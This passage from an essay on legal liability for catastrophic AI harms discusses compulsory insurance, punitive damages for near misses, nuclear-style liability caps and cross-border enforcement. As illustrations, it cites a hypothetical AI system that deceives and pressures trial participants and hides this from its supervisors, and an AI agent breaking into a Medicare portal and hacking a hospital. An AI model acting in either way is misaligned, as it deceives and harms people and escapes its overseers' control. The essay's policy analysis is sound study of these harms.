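Legislators could also threaten executives with prison, or extend liability to a parent company that controls the developer and has money of its own. Most executives would presumably want to avoid causing a trillion-dollar disaster regardless of what their company would owe. The calculation shows that liability by itself adds very little to their caution, but it doesn't measure how cautious they are for other reasons.

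### Compulsory insurance

The company is unlikely to buy insurance voluntarily. A fair premium for full cover would be $10 billion, and 95% of it would pay for losses that the company could otherwise leave to its victims.

If the law made full cover compulsory, an insurer that could check for the precaution would reduce the premium from $10 billion to $5 billion once the company took it, and the company would spend $2 billion to save $5 billion. But if the insurer couldn't check, the premium would stay the same whatever the company did. Compulsory insurance could then make things worse, because a company with no insurance at least risks losing its own assets. Shavell thinks insurers can verify equipment more easily than behaviour, such as how well a nuclear plant trains its operators. AI safety involves a good deal of both equipment and behaviour.

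The company would also be very unlikely to find anyone willing to sell it $1 trillion of cover. If it could buy at most $200 billion, and its own $50 billion remained at stake above that, halving the risk would save it $1.25 billion. The insurance requirement would make the precaution five times as valuable to the company, but the company still wouldn't pay for the precaution.

Insurers also dislike losses that hit many clients at once. They can cover house fires because most houses don't burn down at the same time. If thousands of firms rely on the same model, a single bad update could harm all of them together. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) raises the concern of large losses across many insured firms.

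Trout (2024) argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that the most successful AI developers will tend to be those that most underestimate the dangers. Besides paying claims, compulsory insurance adds an insurer's assessment of the risk and makes the developer pay for that risk before any accident happens. Weil would require more insurance as a model's potentially dangerous capabilities grow. A developer that couldn't get an affordable policy, or persuade its investors to put up the money, couldn't deploy the model. Weil admits that this is partly regulation. In practice it would be a licensing system in which insurers made many of the decisions. They might do this better than a new government agency, or they might refuse to cover anything unfamiliar.

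### Punitive damages for near misses

Because nobody can collect $1 trillion after a catastrophe, Weil wants courts to charge for the risk earlier, by adding punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe.

In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 of them, causing each $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm was therefore $2 billion, which is divided among the victims, so each receives another $20 million.

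This sum is too low unless a near miss is certain to happen and to reach a court. If systems this dangerous had only a one-in-ten chance of failing so visibly, the company would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, so the award would have to be $20 billion. The company in the earlier example creates $10 billion of expected harm. If it had a 20% chance of a near miss, the award would have to be $50 billion, which is everything it owns. If near misses were any rarer, the company couldn't pay the required award.

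Weil accepts that his proposal works badly if near misses are unlikely. The Hugging Face intrusion suggests that they happen, although experts would probably disagree widely about how close it came to a catastrophe. He also accepts, in a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, that companies might learn to prevent small, embarrassing failures without reducing the catastrophic risk. His remedy is to make the damages depend heavily on how closely the failure is linked to that risk, so that a company pays most for failures whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely.

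Punitive damages also face legal obstacles. American courts normally award them only for malice or recklessness, and are reluctant to award large multiples of the ordinary damages. The multiple in Weil's example is 200. Some American rules also forbid insurance against punitive damages, and where those rules apply, a company could pay only out of its own assets.

A jury would also have to choose between, say, a 0.2% risk and a 0.02% risk, which in this case is a difference of $1.8 billion. Weil replies that every safety policy depends at least implicitly on such an estimate, and that a jury has the advantage of seeing how the system failed. He is right that regulation doesn't avoid the problem, but a regulator can require a precaution that is worthwhile across a wide range of estimates, while a jury has to settle on one figure.

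### Copying nuclear liability

Governments have dealt with potentially ruinous accidents before. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) considers civilian nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. The nuclear model has four main parts:

1. The law channels liability to one company, the plant's operator, which pays without proof of fault. Victims don't have to work out whether a supplier was to blame.
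2. The operator must carry insurance or equivalent cover.
3. The law usually caps what the operator owes.
4. Public money pays for some of the harm above the private layer.

The United States introduced layered compensation for nuclear accidents with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes three layers now in place under Europe's Paris Convention of 1960: at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member countries together. The total is less than 0.2% of a trillion-dollar harm, so a similar scheme for AI would need far more money to cover harm on that scale.

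Trout wants to copy much of this. Developers of frontier models would be strictly and exclusively liable, up to a cap, for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have, and they would have to insure against that liability. He expects insurers to pool their money to cover such large risks. Facing little competition, they would have good reason to inspect developers, pay for safety research and share what they learned. The American nuclear industry's experience partly supports this. Its utilities also set up their own inspection body. When one company ignored its warnings, the body took them to the company's board and the regulator, which led to the dismissal of the company's top executives.

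The cap is the most controversial part because it seems to subsidise dangerous behaviour. With a $200 billion cap in the example, the company's insurer would expect to pay $2 billion, and the other $8 billion of expected harm would fall on victims or taxpayers. Weil argues that companies should bear this extreme risk, directly or through insurance. He thinks the nuclear bargain makes sense only for people who see liability mainly as a way to compensate victims, and he points out that regulators at least know how to make reactors safe.

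Trout replies that a company's assets already cap what it can pay. With no insurance and no legal cap, the $50 billion company leaves $9.5 billion of expected harm to other people, so capping liability at $200 billion and insuring it up to that amount would reduce the subsidy. Japan's experience supports him. Japanese law sets no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, but after the 2011 Fukushima disaster the operator needed enormous financial help from the state to compensate victims.

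So a cap well above the company's assets, with compulsory insurance up to the cap, is better than ordinary liability. An uncapped system in which insurers cover as much as they can and courts also charge for near misses would be better still, if it could work. Trout adds that a cap much above $200 billion probably wouldn't make developers more careful and would only discourage them from building AI. In the example, though, a cap above $400 billion would make the $2 billion precaution worth buying. Trout may still be right about real developers, but nobody has tested his claim.

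Channelling could be even harder to copy than the cap. Nuclear law puts liability on the company that runs the plant, while Trout would put it on the company that builds the model. The difference matters little when a developer runs the model on its own servers, but the developer of an open-weight model that a stranger has modified is more like a reactor manufacturer than an operator. Exclusive liability would also let a careless deployer avoid paying. Germany and Austria contested exclusive liability when the Paris Convention was being drafted, because it put efficient compensation ahead of holding the negligent party to account. Tran thinks choosing the right company in such a fragmented industry may be nearly impossible.

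Taxpayers may also question why they should cover losses caused by AI. Governments supported nuclear power partly because they wanted the electricity, but Tran points out that AI is mainly a commercial business whose products aren't clearly a public good. State backing could let companies keep the profits while the public covers the losses. A compensation fund financed by a levy on large developers would partly address this concern.

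### Courts and judgments across borders

Tran's January 2026 paper argues that AI harms cross borders because of how companies build and sell AI, so liability law confined to one country will fit them less and less well. One of its examples is an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. Another is a hypothetical Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model and gives users wrong advice. Local courts can reach the company, but it is unsettled whether the American developer is also liable.

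These examples show that cross-border claims are difficult. They are weaker evidence for the paper's prediction that such harms will become more frequent and severe, since the mayor never went ahead with his case and the chatbot is invented. OpenAI's break-in to the Medicare portal, which happened five months later, is a better example.

Suppose the patient with the late scan lives in Lisbon, the software firm is in Singapore, and the model's developer is in California. The patient has to get through three stages.

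The first is to find a court that will hear the case. Courts often accept claims about harm that happened in their own country, so a Lisbon court might well hear this one. The EU's product liability rules can also make a company in the EU liable, such as the product's importer.

The court must then decide which country's law applies. Under the EU's Rome II Regulation, this is usually the law of the place where the damage occurred, with a special rule for products that gives weight to where the victim lives. Both rules point to Portuguese law. But an agent that harmed people in 40 countries could face claims under 40 different laws. The nuclear conventions largely avoid this problem by sending all claims to the courts of the country where the accident happened, which works because a reactor has a fixed location.

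Finally, if the developer refuses to pay and has no assets in Europe, the patient has to ask an American court to enforce the Portuguese judgment. American courts often enforce foreign compensation awards, but the rules vary by state. The Australian mayor would have found enforcement much harder, because a 2010 US law restricts enforcing foreign defamation judgments that conflict with American free speech protections.

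Punitive damages are especially hard to enforce abroad. The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention, a treaty under which members enforce each other's civil judgments, lets a court refuse any part of an award that goes beyond compensation. Almost all of Weil's near-miss damages do. In his clinical trial example, a foreign court could enforce the $10 million and refuse the $2 billion. He thinks a treaty requiring countries, above all the United States and China, to enforce each other's liability judgments would help a great deal, but he doubts it is feasible.

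Governments could make it easier to collect damages from foreign AI companies by requiring them to keep insurance or a deposit in each country where they sell. A patient harmed in Portugal could then collect there. This would not help if the company did no business in Portugal but its AI agent hacked a Portuguese hospital.

An international fund could pay victims without requiring them to sue. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Covax, the WHO and UNICEF ran no-fault schemes for people injured by vaccines, including in war zones and countries with weak courts. Such a fund would suit an AI accident with many victims whose injuries doctors or accountants can measure. It would be much harder to use for slow harms like biased decisions, where people dispute whether any injury has occurred.

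### When a state answers for a company

Victims may also seek compensation from the company's government. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 rules, a state is not normally responsible for what a private company does. It becomes responsible if the company exercises governmental authority or acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the company's conduct as its own. A state would probably be responsible for a military contractor that runs an agent on a ministry's orders. The United States would not be responsible for OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal, because nothing suggests that the US government directed it.

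A state can also be responsible for its own failure to prevent harm. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a privately owned smelter that had damaged land in Washington State. By analogy, a government that knew a company was about to run an uncontrollable system, and could have stopped it, might owe compensation to the countries the system harmed. But governments disagree about how far this duty applies to computer networks. Australia would also have to show that American officials knew or should have known about the danger, which would be hard for a breach that OpenAI itself took weeks to discover.

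Space law is much stricter. Under a 1972 treaty, the state that launches an object must pay for any damage it does on the ground, without proof of fault and even if a private company built and owned it. A similar rule for AI would give victims' governments a defendant that can pay far more than $50 billion, and would give every government a strong reason to supervise its developers. The United States and China have the most to lose from such a rule, so they would be the least likely to accept it.

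### Objections from companies and small developers

One objection to strict liability is that it would slow down an important industry by making companies pay for accidents they couldn't have prevented. Weil answers that a company facing the true cost of its risks gives up only projects whose risks exceed their benefits. That is correct if the company also receives the benefits. Suppose a diagnostic system is worth €50 million to patients and its developer, but the developer keeps only €10 million and expects €15 million in claims. Strict liability would then stop a product that benefits society.

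Weil would use subsidies to deal with this, since governments already spend billions on useful AI and can reward benefits directly without excusing harm. A grant of a little over €5 million would be enough in this case. But officials would have to recognise which products deserve a grant, and Weil himself doubts their ability to judge AI systems when he argues against detailed regulation.

Another objection is that courts make mistakes. A company that can't predict what a jury will do may stay out of a market or avoid anything new. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) suggests that governments could set safety standards in advance and let companies that comply pay reduced damages, or in some cases none. AI companies would have good reason to like this approach. It's sensible for familiar dangers, like a medical device that overheats. But regulators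 don't yet know which rules are right for frontier AI, and the approach would protect a company that had followed the rules even if they were wrong.

Weil replies that strict liability is in one respect more predictable than fault, because nobody has to argue about what reasonable care means for a new technology. Courts could still misjudge what caused the harm and how large it was. The punitive damages he proposes would also be very hard to predict.

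Small developers may also be unable to afford the insurance. Tran warns that minimum cover on the scale required for nuclear power could exclude whole countries with little capital or weak insurance markets. Tran also warns that start-ups may be unable to absorb the risk if the law channels liability to them. Rules that drove out start-ups would benefit the largest AI companies, though Trout notes that researchers expect the industry to produce natural monopolies anyway.

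The rule could instead depend on what a system can do. A company with an app that sorts holiday photos would need no catastrophe insurance. A start-up whose product had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $100 million of harm would need cover, but a fair premium would be only $10,000, plus the insurer's costs. Small firms could afford that more easily than they could meet a rule requiring them to own $100 million before they start. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that financial requirements can keep out firms with few assets, and a firm that could easily pay for the risk it creates might still fail an asset test.

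Channelling liability for catastrophes to the companies that build frontier models would also protect the small firms that build products with those models. But a small firm that trained a very dangerous model of its own would need as much insurance as a large one, and might not be able to get it. Refusing to exempt the small firm is harsh, but a trillion-dollar accident would do the same damage whoever caused it, and a small firm could pay for even less of the damage than a large one.
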